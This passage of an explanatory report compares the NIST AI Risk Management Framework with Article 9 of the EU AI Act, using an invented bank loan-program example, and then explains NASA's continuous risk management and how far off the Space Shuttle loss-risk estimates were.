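Because the subcategories are general, NIST publishes an online companion, the Playbook, which suggests actions for achieving them. Like the framework, the Playbook is voluntary, and users can use whichever suggestions suit them.

A profile adapts the framework to a particular setting. The bank could write a current profile of how it manages AI risk today and a target profile of how it wants to manage that risk. If the current profile shows that only the vendor has tested the program and the target profile calls for independent tests, the bank knows to budget for them. Other profiles cover a use, such as hiring, or a technology that many industries share. NIST does not prescribe a template, and other organizations can write profiles too. NIST (2025) points to one by the US State Department on AI and human rights, written for governments, companies and civil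 society.

The best-known profile concerns generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page dates it to 26 July 2024. The profile, NIST AI 600-1, describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, such as confidently stated falsehoods, leaks of personal data and help with making weapons. It proposes more than 200 actions, arranged by the subcategories of the AI RMF. If the bank added a chatbot to explain refusals to applicants, the bank would need this profile, because the chatbot could invent a reason unrelated to the decision.

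### Who decides what is safe enough

The AI RMF lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance, defined as its readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. MEASURE 2.6, the subcategory on safety, compares a system's residual risk with that tolerance, not with an outside limit.

Suppose a second bank buys the same loan program but tolerates a wrong-refusal rate of only 2%. The program's rate is 3% at both banks, so it fails at the second and passes at the first, even though both have followed the framework. "Bear" is also an odd word for this decision, because most of the loss falls on the applicants.

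An organisation's risk tolerance also affects how hard it looks for problems. Under GOVERN 1.3, the tolerance determines how much risk management the organisation does. Under MEASURE 1.3, organisations consult affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". A bank with a high tolerance for wrong refusals therefore has less reason to consult the people who could tell it how much harm those refusals do.

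Critics object that a company can't show its system is safe enough by measuring it against a limit it chose itself. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, makes this objection about the developers of the most advanced models, who decide for themselves how much protection is enough. It proposes that NIST and other federal agencies set hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires, much as the government already does for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens, and that independent examiners check the safeguards. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, so they would not help the bank choose between 2% and 5%, but the objection applies equally to its loans.

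NIST does not set a level of acceptable risk, because that level depends heavily on the application and its context, changes with technology and social norms, and varies with an organisation's priorities and resources. NIST also thinks that trying to eliminate all risk can waste resources that would do more good elsewhere. Organisations should follow any limits already set by a law, regulator or profession, and define a "reasonable" tolerance themselves only where no such guidance exists.

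NIST says little about how to choose a risk tolerance. As with the draft European standard, no single number would suit every use, but NIST could have called on organisations to justify their tolerance in writing to somebody outside the company, or to consult the people who bear the risk before setting it, without fixing any level itself. NIST partly acknowledges the problem, saying that the framework may not yet be readily applicable in contexts where questions about tolerance remain unresolved.

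The framework contains one general stopping rule. When severe harm is occurring, significant harm is imminent or catastrophic risks are present, the organisation should safely stop development and deployment until it can manage the risks sufficiently. But the organisation itself judges which harms are severe and what management is sufficient.

There is no certificate for following the AI RMF. A vendor that claims to follow it may have worked through all 72 subcategories or just three. A buyer learns much more from the vendor's target profile, risk tolerance and test results.

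### Use in state law and by regulators

A voluntary framework can gain legal weight when legislators refer to it. Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, required deployers of high-risk systems to have a risk management programme and made the AI RMF one benchmark for whether the programme was reasonable. The legislature postponed the law before it took effect.

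Both laws refer to the latest version of NIST's document, so NIST can change what counts as good practice in these states by revising it. Neither reference specifies how much risk is acceptable, so a company in Texas could earn a legal defence partly by staying within a limit it had set for itself.

Regulators of particular industries are better placed to question such a limit. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has written a framework for its examiners (OCC, 2026). It covers banks' use of AI in lending, payments, fraud detection and other everyday business, and includes illustrative risk tiers and sections on testing, vendors and independent challenge. An examiner who asked the bank to defend its 5% limit would provide an outside check that the AI RMF lacks.

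### Evidence of its effects

There is very little evidence that the AI RMF makes AI systems safer. When NIST published the framework in 2023, it left evaluations of the framework's effectiveness to future work, including ways to measure improvements in trustworthiness. Nearly all the benefits NIST expected were improvements in how organisations using the framework work, such as clearer records, better awareness of trade-offs and more sharing of information. An organisation could achieve all of these without reducing the number of people its systems harm.

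There is more evidence that organisations use the framework than that it works. NIST collects examples from organisations that build on it, and it has been translated into Japanese and Arabic. But self-reported examples don't show what would have happened without the framework. A bank that volunteers to follow the AI RMF was probably already more careful than its competitors, so a lower error rate would be weak evidence that the framework helped. A convincing study would have to follow similar organisations before and after some of them adopted the framework, and count errors or complaints rather than policies.

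### The revision

NIST planned from the start to update the framework and to review it formally no later than 2028. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from it, according to NIST's summary of the plan. NIST says it is revising the framework, but version 1.0 was still the current text in early December 2026.

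How much will change depends on how broadly NIST reads the instruction. The 2023 text does not mention misinformation or climate change by name, but the generative AI profile discusses misinformation and so may need more editing. On a narrow reading, the main loss from the framework itself would be GOVERN 3, the category on diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce. On a broad reading, NIST could also remove MEASURE 2.12, on environmental impact, or weaken the material on fairness and bias. Weakening the fairness material would matter far more to the bank's applicants, because the bank compares refusal rates between groups under MEASURE 2.11. Federal law would still prohibit discrimination in lending, but the bank would have less guidance on how to find it.

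On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" or "SI", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order applies to websites, reports and other non-statutory documents, but agencies don't have to rewrite existing ones. For now, the new term covers the same systems as the existing legal definition of AI. The president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new definition for Congress to consider.

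The new name is easy to misunderstand, because "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities, but in federal usage it now includes a program that screens loan applications. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December. By the day after the order, NIST had renamed its main page on the subject *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017), but the page still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old name. Anyone looking for current US guidance has to search for both terms.

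NIST has continued to add to the framework during the revision. On 7 April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. NIST says the profile will point operators to specific risk management practices to consider, so it will presumably be voluntary too.

NIST is also working on what organisations should do when something goes wrong. The AI RMF gives little guidance on this. MANAGE 4.3 calls for telling affected communities about incidents and errors and following a process to respond to them, but it sets no deadline and doesn't define an incident. More than 400 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere discussed incident management at a workshop in May 2026. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on their views, covering attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction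 or unintended actions. NIST also plans to update its guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents and clarify how developers, deployers and users should divide responsibility. A clearer division would help settle whether the bank or the vendor has to investigate when the program suddenly starts declining twice as many people.

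## Where Article 9 and the NIST framework match and where they do not

Suppose the US vendor of the loan program has achieved all 72 outcomes in the AI RMF and now wants to sell the program to banks in the EU. Annex III covers credit scoring, so a version released from 2 December 2027 onwards would need an Article 9 process. Following the AI RMF gives the vendor no presumption of conformity. The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022) describes the framework as "not a compliance mechanism". But much of the work the vendor has already done overlaps with what Article 9 requires.

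### Article 9 against the 72 subcategories

In the table, "full" means the vendor's existing work would also satisfy that part of Article 9. "Partial" means the vendor has to add something, and "none" means no NIST subcategory covers the point. The ratings are based on the wording of the two texts, and some of the "partial" ratings are debatable.

| Paragraph | What Article 9 provides | Closest AI RMF subcategories | Match |
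|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A documented system that the provider implements and maintains | GOVERN 1.4, 1.5, 2.1 | Full |
| 2 | A continuous process over the system's life, with regular review | GOVERN 1.5, MEASURE 3.1, MANAGE 4.1 | Full |
| 2(a) | Identify and analyse risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | MAP 1.1, 5.1, MEASURE 2.6, 2.10, 2.11 | Partial |
| 2(b) | Estimate and evaluate risks in intended use and foreseeable misuse | MAP 5.1 | Partial |
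| 2(c) | Evaluate risks that monitoring reveals after release | MEASURE 2.4, 3.1, MANAGE 4.1 | Full |
| 2(d) | Adopt targeted measures | MANAGE 1.2, 1.3 | Partial |
| 3 | Covers only risks that design or technical information can reduce | – | None |
| 4 | Consider how the Act's requirements interact | MAP 1.6 | Partial |
| 5 | Acceptable residual risk from each hazard | – | None |
| 5 | Acceptable overall residual risk | MEASURE 2.6, MANAGE 1.1, 1.4 | Partial |
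| 5 | Design changes first, then safeguards | – | None |
| 5 | Information and, where appropriate, training for deployers | MAP 2.2, MANAGE 1.4 | Partial |
| 5 | Consider deployers' knowledge and the context of use | MAP 1.1, 3.4 | Full |
| 6 | Test to choose measures and to ensure consistent performance and compliance | MEASURE 2.3, 2.5 | Partial |
| 7 | Option to test in real-world conditions | MEASURE 2.2, 2.3 | Partial |
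| 8 | Test during development and before release | MEASURE 2.3, 2.5, 2.6 | Full |
| 8 | Metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance | MAP 1.5, MEASURE 1.1 | Partial |
| 9 | Consider minors and other vulnerable groups | MAP 1.1, 5.1, MEASURE 2.11 | Partial |
| 10 | Option to combine the work with other EU risk procedures | – | None |

Paragraphs 3, 7 and 10 of Article 9 add no duties, so the vendor has no gap to fill if the NIST framework does not match them. Paragraph 3 narrows the article's scope, and paragraphs 7 and 10 grant permissions.

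### Work the vendor can reuse

The full matches mostly concern process. The vendor already has written policies, named managers and review dates. Its monitoring plan under MANAGE 4.1 covers user feedback, appeals and cases where a loan officer overrode the program. This plan could form the core of the one that Article 72 requires. For MAP 3.4, the vendor has defined how loan officers show that they can use the program properly, while Article 9 only requires the vendor to consider what training they are likely to have.

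The vendor can use the description it wrote for MAP 1.1 as its statement of intended purpose, but has to revise it. A program tested on American borrowers may perform differently in Poland, where credit records and forms of employment differ. So even where the two frameworks match fully, the vendor usually has to repeat the method to get new results.

Under MEASURE 1.1, the vendor already lists the risks it doesn't measure, and the NIST Playbook suggests adding the reasons. That record would help an EU inspector, but Article 9 still requires the vendor to estimate any risk to applicants that it can't measure directly and to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

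### Residual risk and the order of measures

Article 9 and the NIST framework differ most on residual risk. Suppose the vendor allows the program to wrongly decline up to 5% of creditworthy applicants. The program wrongly declines 300 out of 10,000, or 3%, and passes. But 500 of the 10,000 are recent immigrants with short credit histories, and the program wrongly declines 100 of them, or 20%. Among the other 9,500 applicants, the rate is about 2%.

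A vendor that follows MEASURE 2.11 would probably find this difference, because it has to evaluate fairness and document the results. No subcategory then requires it to decide whether 20% is acceptable. Under MANAGE 1.3 the vendor may accept a high-priority risk, but if it chooses another response, it need not judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Article 9 requires the vendor to make that judgement about the hazard of short credit histories, whatever the overall rate.

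The AI RMF comes closer to Article 9 on residual risk for the system as a whole, but MEASURE 2.6 limits that risk only for safety, and MANAGE 1.4 requires only documentation. NIST also defines residual risk in two ways. An introductory chapter defines it as the risk that remains after treatment, and MANAGE 1.4 defines it as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". Read literally, the second definition leaves out what remains of a risk that the vendor has reduced but not eliminated, so the vendor should use the first for Article 9.

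The AI RMF also sets no fixed order for measures. Under MANAGE 1.2, the vendor sets priorities by impact, likelihood and "available resources or methods". It could reasonably decide that a warning to banks about short credit histories is cheap and good enough for now. Under Article 9(5), it would first have to try changing the program, for example to accept records of rent payments or foreign credit reports. A vendor with good AI RMF records may have already tried such changes, but it probably hasn't recorded why it rejected further design changes.

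### Rights, misuse and thresholds

A risk register built on the AI RMF includes the vendor's own losses, which the vendor can set aside for Article 9(2)(a). It may also omit some rights that EU law protects. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on grounds that include language and property, but a vendor that designed its fairness tests around US lending law may never have compared applicants on those grounds. Under paragraph 9, the vendor would also have to consider people under 18 and other vulnerable groups. Minors rarely apply for loans, but some applicants may have disabilities that affect their income or how they fill in the form.

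A vendor can easily miss misuse because MAP 5.1 calls for estimates based on "expected use", past uses and similar evidence. NIST mentions anticipating risks beyond intended use as a benefit of mapping, but no subcategory requires an estimate of those risks. The vendor would have to add them itself, such as the risk that a bank uses a program built for small loans to screen mortgage applicants.

Article 9(8) requires vendors to set thresholds before testing, but NIST allows organisations to perform the framework's functions in any order. Most users would record their tolerance under MAP 1.5 before measuring anything, but a vendor could find a 20% error rate among immigrants and then set a tolerance of 25%. To comply with Article 9(8), it needs dated records showing that it chose the threshold first. A careful user of the framework may already have the uncertainty figures needed for a probabilistic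 threshold, because NIST recommends reporting them.

### Proof before sale

Several AI RMF subcategories call for a system to be "demonstrated" valid, reliable or safe, without specifying to whom. Article 11 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market. The documentation must show that the system meets the requirements and give authorities the information they need to check this.

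The loan vendor's records may be thorough but still inadequate as proof. They might show that the vendor evaluated bias in March and discussed the results in April, but the EU file has to link a requirement to a measure, the measure to a test, and the test to a result that meets the threshold. Most of the extra work for this part is linking existing records, unless this reveals that the vendor never ran a necessary test.

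### Where the AI RMF is wider

Article 9 concerns one high-risk system and its provider, while the AI RMF applies to any AI system and also to the organisations that buy or use one. A bank could use the AI RMF for the loan program and for a fraud alert that the Act doesn't class as high-risk.

The NIST framework also covers organisational culture. GOVERN 4.1 calls for policies that foster critical thinking and a "safety-first mindset", for example by protecting a data scientist who objects to a release date. Article 9 has no similar provision, though the quality management system that Article 17 requires of providers covers some of the same management duties. NIST concedes that using the framework will not by itself create the right culture or incentives.

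Drum, a lawyer, compares the two texts in *Navigating the AI Act* and finds that the AI RMF gives more detailed guidance on third parties. If the loan vendor builds on another company's pre-trained model, it monitors that model under MANAGE 3.2 and records its controls for outside components under MAP 4.2. Article 9 makes the vendor responsible for the risks of the finished program, including those from the purchased model, but gives no steps for examining that model. The vendor would do well to keep using the AI RMF for third-party risks.

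The AI RMF covers some harms to society that Article 9 does not. Suppose forty banks use the same program, and in a recession it cuts lending at all of them in the same week. Under the AI RMF, the damage to the economy would be a harm to an interconnected system. Article 9 would cover the damage only where it affected people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and a business's loss of its credit line might not be covered.

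Under MAP 3.1 of the AI RMF, the vendor also examines the program's benefits, such as approving reliable borrowers whom loan officers used to turn down. This gives a fuller picture of the program, but it also makes it easier to excuse harm to one group by pointing to gains for another.

Finally, under MANAGE 1.1, the vendor should decide whether the system achieves its purpose and whether development or deployment should proceed. Under Article 9, the vendor must stop only if the residual risk is unacceptable. A harmless program that predicts loan repayment no better than chance could pass a test of risk alone, though it would fail the Act's separate accuracy requirement. The AI RMF covers usefulness directly, but leaves the judgment to a vendor that hopes to sell the program.

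### Published comparisons and their methods

In April 2022, while the AI Act and the NIST framework were still drafts, the Future of Life Institute's *Lessons from the NIST AI RMF for the EU AI Act* suggested that EU legislators borrow from NIST. The institute, which works on risks from technology, argued that providers could comply with Article 9(2) using any system they liked, so their methods would vary widely. It said providers could adopt NIST's functions as a common structure, which would also cut costs for companies that operate in both the EU and the US. It also wanted the EU to encourage risk assessments for all AI systems and to involve a wider range of affected people.

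The final Article 9 still covers only high-risk systems and does not prescribe such a structure. The European standard is meant to provide the common method instead. The institute also expected companies to adopt the AI RMF partly for protection in court. That incentive depends on state legislatures, and *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) reports that Colorado has repealed and replaced the law that would have offered this protection.

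NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page lists about a dozen crosswalks, which compare the AI RMF with other texts. Outside organisations supplied most of them. NIST reviews each crosswalk before listing it, but warns that a listing does not imply endorsement of the other text or comprehensive coverage.

The only NIST comparison that includes the AI Act is dated 26 January 2023, uses the proposed version of the law and is marked "Draft for Comment". NIST matched words rather than duties, for example pairing "Fair – with Harmful Bias Managed" with "Non-discrimination". The Future of Life Institute, however, had listed managing bias and non-discrimination among the terms on which the two texts diverged. The loan vendor could not learn from either comparison what it has to do about a 20% error rate.

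Microsoft supplied a more detailed crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard. The version that NIST hosts pairs each NIST subcategory with clauses of the standard but doesn't rate how closely they match. For MEASURE 2.6, which includes a limit on residual risk, it lists the headings for event logs, monitoring, verification and risk assessment, so a reader can't tell whether any of those clauses contains a comparable limit.

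The layout of a comparison also affects which differences it shows. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law arranges its analysis of several frameworks by NIST's four functions. This works well for finding common ground, but leaves no natural place for a requirement without a NIST counterpart. Starting from Article 9 avoids that problem but hides what the AI RMF adds.

Dhiman thinks that clause-level crosswalks can mislead even when each pairing is reasonable, because the instruments differ in legal status, in what they govern and in how they define risk. The loan program is high-risk under the Act because of its use, but a company that measured the program's actual effects might find a modest risk. Dhiman recommends recording both the legal classification and the measured risk, so that a favourable measurement never replaces the classification. This is sound advice, and the vendor can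 follow it by adding one field to its register.

Dhiman's scheme compares the AI Act, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 across five layers, such as legal purpose and evidence, and eight subject areas, such as data and human oversight. Dhiman derived it from documents and has not tested it on real companies. It matches Article 9 with NIST's Map and Measure functions, and Manage with monitoring and incident reports. This seems too coarse, because Article 9 also requires risk management measures and a judgement on residual risk, and the nearest NIST subcategories are in Manage. A company that relied on this pairing might overlook the part of Article 9 where it needs to add the most.

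Drum correctly notes that both texts define risk through probability and severity and rely on risk assessment, testing and documentation. Drum also contrasts the Act's defined risk tolerances with the lack of any in the AI RMF, but this contrast holds only for the Act's bans and risk classes. Article 9 sets no level of acceptable risk for the systems it covers. The loan vendor has to propose a level under either text, but under the Act an EU authority can challenge it.

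### EU-US work on shared terms

The EU and the US tried to bring their approaches closer through the Trade and Technology Council, a forum for their officials. Its December 2022 roadmap set out joint work on terminology, on standards and tools, and on tracking AI risks. It included plans for a public collection of metrics and common tests. It also acknowledged that the two sides might differ over "possible legal responsibility for the establishment of a risk management system", which is the subject of Article 9. The European Commission's *Stakeholder Event on the EU-U.S. TTC Joint Roadmap for Trustworthy AI* (2023) adds that each side would keep full autonomy and that the forum would not write standards.

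The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's terminology group made the most visible progress. Its first list, *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, contained 65 terms. The experts did not aim for complete harmonisation, and they left out terms that legislators were still negotiating because they did not want to interfere. This was diplomatically sensible, but it excluded some of the terms companies most needed agreement on.

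A second edition followed in April 2024, after a meeting in Leuven (Nextgov, *US, EU update shared AI taxonomy, unveil new research alliance*, 2024). After receiving 34 contributions from outside experts, the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council added 13 terms, including "AI system" and "training data", and amended 24. The roadmap had named risk, risk management and risk tolerance as concepts needing a shared understanding, but none of them is among the new or amended terms. The loan vendor can use the list to explain "harmful bias" to a European bank, but it can't use the list to work out how much of that bias is acceptable.

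### What "60–70% done" counts

Vendors of compliance services often tell AI RMF users that most of their work for the AI Act is finished. Braidwood, in *NIST AI RMF vs EU AI Act*, puts the head start at "approximately 60-70%". Braidwood heads GLACIS, a company with an interest in the subject. The figure may be a fair impression of how much the texts have in common, but the 19 rows of the comparison with Article 9 can produce almost any percentage:

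| What counts as done | All 19 rows | Without the three rows that create no duty |
|---|---|---|
| Full matches only | 26% | 31% |
| Full matches, plus half of each partial match | 53% | 59% |
| Any match, full or partial | 79% | 88% |

The result also depends on how the analyst divides Article 9. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza et al., 2026) splits it into 13 requirements, such as continuous operation, user training and performance testing. The list is an overview and omits the judgement on residual risk and the thresholds set in advance. The AI RMF has at least a partial counterpart for all 13 requirements, so an analyst who used this list could report a 100% match.

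The coverage figure even changes with the direction of the comparison, so a salesperson could quote whichever percentage was more useful. TheArtOfService's *Cross-Framework Mapping* gives 38% coverage (three of eight items) when it maps the OECD's recommendation on AI, a set of international principles, to the AI RMF, and 13% (seven of 52) in the opposite direction. The page with the 13% figure also gives the number of gaps as 39 in one place and 45 in another.

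These figures don't measure how much work each requirement takes. The loan vendor might need two weeks to write better instructions for banks and six months to redesign the program for people with short credit histories, yet each task fills one row. A high percentage also isn't enough to comply, because the vendor can't lawfully sell the program if it meets every requirement except the one that residual risk be acceptable. Article 9 is only one of the requirements for high-risk systems, so a percentage for this article doesn't cover data quality, logs or the conformity assessment.

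A company that hears such a claim should ask for a list of the unmatched requirements and an estimate of how long each would take to meet. For the loan vendor, the list would start with a judgement on each hazard, reasons for rejecting further design changes, thresholds with dates, and an analysis of misuse.

### Whether the revision will separate them

Most of the deletions likely to result from the White House's instruction to NIST would hardly affect the comparison. MEASURE 2.12, on environmental impact, has no counterpart in Article 9, so removing it would bring the two texts slightly closer in scope.

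Two changes would matter more. If NIST dropped GOVERN 3, the diversity category, it would also lose GOVERN 3.2, which covers who oversees an AI system and how people and software share the work. GOVERN 3.2 has little to do with diversity, and it is useful preparation for the Act's human oversight requirement. If NIST weakened MEASURE 2.11, on fairness, a US vendor might no longer look for the 20% error rate among immigrants, and would discover it only when preparing for the EU market or after a European bank had started using the program.

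The European standard will probably widen the gap more than the US revision will. Its draft includes a hierarchy of risk control and separate criteria for overall residual risk, both of which the AI RMF lacks. NIST has promised to keep aligning its framework with international standards, and in August 2025 it added a revised comparison with ISO/IEC 23894 to its crosswalk page. But the Commission's researchers found that standard, among others, insufficient for Article 9. Aligning the AI RMF with international standards therefore may not bring it any closer to what the loan vendor needs in Europe.

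## NASA's continuous risk management

*HAL 9000 and the EU AI Act* advises people working on Article 9 to read NIST AI 100-1 and NASA's risk management handbook. Yuzifovich, an AI executive at the Hitachi company GlobalLogic, wrote it for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, while the Act was still a draft. Yuzifovich praises NASA's continuous risk management for letting a risk management system evolve, but the advice is only two sentences long and doesn't match any NASA step to a paragraph of Article 9.

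NASA has since rewritten the handbook. The new edition is the first update since 2011, according to NASA's *Updated Handbook Takes a Comprehensive and Integrated Approach to Risk Management* (2025). The edition's first volume, *NASA Risk Management Handbook* by Dezfuli, Guarro and colleagues (2024), explains the principles, and the second gives examples. Both volumes are guidance. The binding rules are in NASA's *Agency Risk Management Procedural Requirements* (2022), usually called NPR 8000.4C. NASA's employees must follow them, and contractors must do so as far as their contracts require.

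NASA defines risk as the potential to fall short of stated objectives. These include safety, technical success, security, cost and schedule, so risk covers possible launch delays as well as possible deaths. The agency manages these risks through two linked processes. Risk-informed decision making (RIDM) helps a project choose a design, and continuous risk management (CRM) addresses the risks of carrying it out.

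### Choosing between designs

NASA added risk-informed decision making (RIDM) to its rules in 2008 so that people making major choices would understand the risks of each option. A project team first sets its objectives, decides how to measure them and lists possible designs. Analysts then estimate how each design would perform and how uncertain that estimate is. Finally, experts and other interested people discuss the results, and a decision-maker selects a design, accepts its risks and records the reasons.

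This example uses two designs for a scientific instrument that should weigh no more than 50 kg. The masses are invented, and the calculation assumes normally distributed errors.

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected mass | 44 kg | 47 kg |
| Standard deviation | 6 kg | 1.5 kg |
| Chance of exceeding 50 kg | 16% | 2% |
| Mass with a 10% chance of being exceeded | 51.7 kg | 48.9 kg |

Design A has the lower expected mass, but it is much more likely to end up too heavy. The last row compares the designs at the same level of risk. A team willing to accept a 10% risk of missing its target could promise 48.9 kg with design B, but couldn't even promise 50 kg with design A. It might still choose A if that instrument would collect far better data, because RIDM informs the decision without reducing it to one number.

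The performance levels on which the choice was based become the baseline requirements for CRM. If the team later finds that it can't meet one of them, it has to return to RIDM and negotiate a new baseline with the organizational level above it.

### One risk through the cycle

Continuous risk management (CRM) has five steps: identify, analyse, plan, track and control. The team communicates and documents its work throughout. The Space Shuttle, a reusable crewed spacecraft that flew from 1981 to 2011, provides an example. At launch, its winged orbiter was attached to a large fuel tank covered in insulating foam. To comply with a federal directive, NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam in the 1990s, and more debris began to hit the orbiter. According to *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014), this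 raised the total risk of losing the crew by about 80%. The example applies NASA's current rules to the foam, with invented probabilities and limits.

The team first identifies the risk in a statement with four parts:

- **Condition:** the new foam sheds more debris during launch.
- **Departure from the plan:** a large piece hits the orbiter.
- **Affected asset:** the heat-resistant front edge of the wing.
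- **Consequence:** hot gas enters the damaged wing on the way home, and NASA loses the orbiter and crew.

The condition is a fact the team can check now, while the other events may never happen. If the team wrote only "foam debris", its analysts wouldn't know which probability to estimate.

Analysts estimate the probability of each link in the chain. Suppose a large piece of foam hits the wing's edge on 5% of flights, 10% of hits break the edge, and 80% of breaks destroy the orbiter. The risk per flight is 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.80, which is 0.4%, or 1 in 250. But if nobody has tested how easily foam breaks the edge, the 10% could be anything from 2% to 40%. The risk per flight would then be between 1 in 1,250 and about 1 in 60. NASA expects analysts to examine such uncertainty when it could change the decision.

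This calculation doesn't suit sabotage or hacking, because the likelihood of an attack can change quickly with politics. For those risks, NASA recommends assuming an attack will happen and estimating the chance that it succeeds.

Whether 1 in 250 is acceptable depends on limits the project set in advance. For example, it might tolerate at most a 1 in 100 chance of losing the crew from all causes and aim for 1 in 200. Dezfuli and colleagues suggest dividing each figure by the number of significant risks, usually ten or fewer. With ten risks, the limit for each is 1 in 1,000 and the goal is 1 in 2,000. A risk above the limit, such as the foam risk at 1 in 250, is red (unacceptable). A risk between the limit and the goal is yellow (marginal), and one that meets the goal is green (acceptable).

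In the planning step, the manager gives the risk one of six dispositions:

| Disposition | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Accept | Recording the reasons and assumptions, and when to review them |
| Mitigate | Making a plan to reduce the risk, with a fallback and a way to measure progress |
| Watch | Setting triggers, such as an event or a date, for another decision |
| Research | Getting the information needed to decide |
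| Close | Recording why the risk no longer needs managing, with management's approval |
| Elevate | Passing the decision up a level when none of the others is possible |

For mitigation, watching and research, the manager must also name who will do the work. Here, the manager might begin with research and have engineers fire foam at a spare wing panel. If the test confirms the 10% estimate, the manager could switch to mitigation and put the tank engineers in charge of improving the foam. If they reduce hits from 5% of flights to 1%, the risk falls to 1 in 1,250. That is yellow, so the manager may accept it but must report it to the next level.

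The team then tracks hits with launch cameras. Suppose large pieces hit the wing's edge on two of the next ten flights. If the 1% estimate were right, two or more hits in ten flights would happen less than 1% of the time. In the control step, the manager should therefore reopen the analysis and reconsider whether to keep flying, even if both crews landed safely.

### Who accepts the risk

NASA requires one manager, not a committee, to be accountable for accepting a safety risk. The manager signs a form that sets out the technical case, the assumptions and the aggregate risk (the risk from all causes together). The case must establish that the project has done everything practical to reduce the risk.

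A technical authority, such as a senior safety engineer independent of the project, must also sign. This person confirms that the case is sound, that the manager has the authority to accept the risk and that the risk is acceptable. If the technical authority disagrees, the decision moves up a level. Even if they agree, the manager reports the decision one level up, because someone there has to track the combined risk.

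The astronauts' official spokesperson and supervisors must formally consent to risks on the astronauts' behalf. NASA's Administrator consents to risks to the general public. The Administrator's consent protects the public less than it seems to, because the Administrator also runs the agency that wants to fly the mission.

The same rules cover decisions that managers might not think of as accepting risk, such as canceling a promised flight test or relaxing a safety requirement. The manager has to justify and sign these decisions too. This is one of NASA's most useful rules, because managers under time pressure are more likely to drop a test than to announce that they are accepting more risk.

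### Weaknesses of risk matrices

Many organisations rate risks on a five-by-five matrix, with likelihood on one axis and consequence on the other. Each cell is green, yellow or red. NASA projects routinely used a standard version. The matrix is quick and easy to read, but it can rank risks in the wrong order.

Suppose "possible" means a probability of 1% to 10%, "likely" means 10% to 50%, and "major" means a loss of $10 million to $100 million. A 9% chance of losing $90 million is possible and major. An 11% chance of losing $11 million is likely and major, so it ranks higher. But the first risk has an expected loss of $8.1 million and the second $1.2 million.

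A matrix also fails to show how risks add up. If ten independent faults could each destroy a spacecraft, the probability that at least one does so is:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₀)

Ten faults could all fall in the same cell of the matrix whether each has a probability of 0.1% or 1%, but the probability that at least one occurs is about 1% in the first case and almost 10% in the second. A single position in the matrix also does not show uncertainty, such as the range from 1 in 1,250 to 1 in 60 for the foam.

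Dezfuli and colleagues write that assessing and classifying risks in one step, by placing them in a matrix on mostly qualitative grounds, "can no longer be considered valid". They want analysts to estimate the risk first and then compare it with the limits for the objective it threatens. A project may still display the result in a matrix, but must base the cell boundaries on those limits. It must also assess the aggregate risk to each objective separately.

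Dividing the overall limit by the number of risks also has a weakness. A team could split the original foam risk of 1 in 250 into five entries, one for each part of the tank, with a risk of 1 in 1,250 each. Every entry would meet the limit of 1 in 1,000, although the crew would be in just as much danger. If the team recounted its risks, it would have 14, and the limit would tighten to 1 in 1,400, which all five entries would exceed. Dezfuli and colleagues acknowledge that their examples don't prove that the rule always works, which is one reason for the separate check on aggregate risk.

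### How wrong the Shuttle estimates were

The Shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked past O-rings, the rubber seals between sections of a booster rocket. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the risk of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

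NASA had earlier stopped the risk analysis that might have corrected this belief. *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, a paper in NASA's archive, reports that risk estimates early in the Apollo programme were disturbingly high. The agency stopped making them to prevent public concern, and later avoided risk analysis for the Shuttle too.

In 2011, NASA used 30 years of flight experience to calculate what the risk had really been. collectSPACE reported the results for the early flights:

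| Estimate | Risk of losing a Shuttle per flight |
|---|---|
| Management, before Challenger | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers, before Challenger | about 1 in 100 |
| Retrospective, first nine flights | 1 in 9 |
| Retrospective, next 16 flights, including Challenger | 1 in 10 |

The engineers were far closer than management, but they too underestimated the risk, by a factor of about ten. The retrospective figures are uncertain. Benjamin and colleagues give 1 in 12 for the first flight. At the rates in the table, NASA should have lost two or three Shuttles in its first 25 flights, but it lost one. The estimates may be somewhat high, or NASA may have been lucky.

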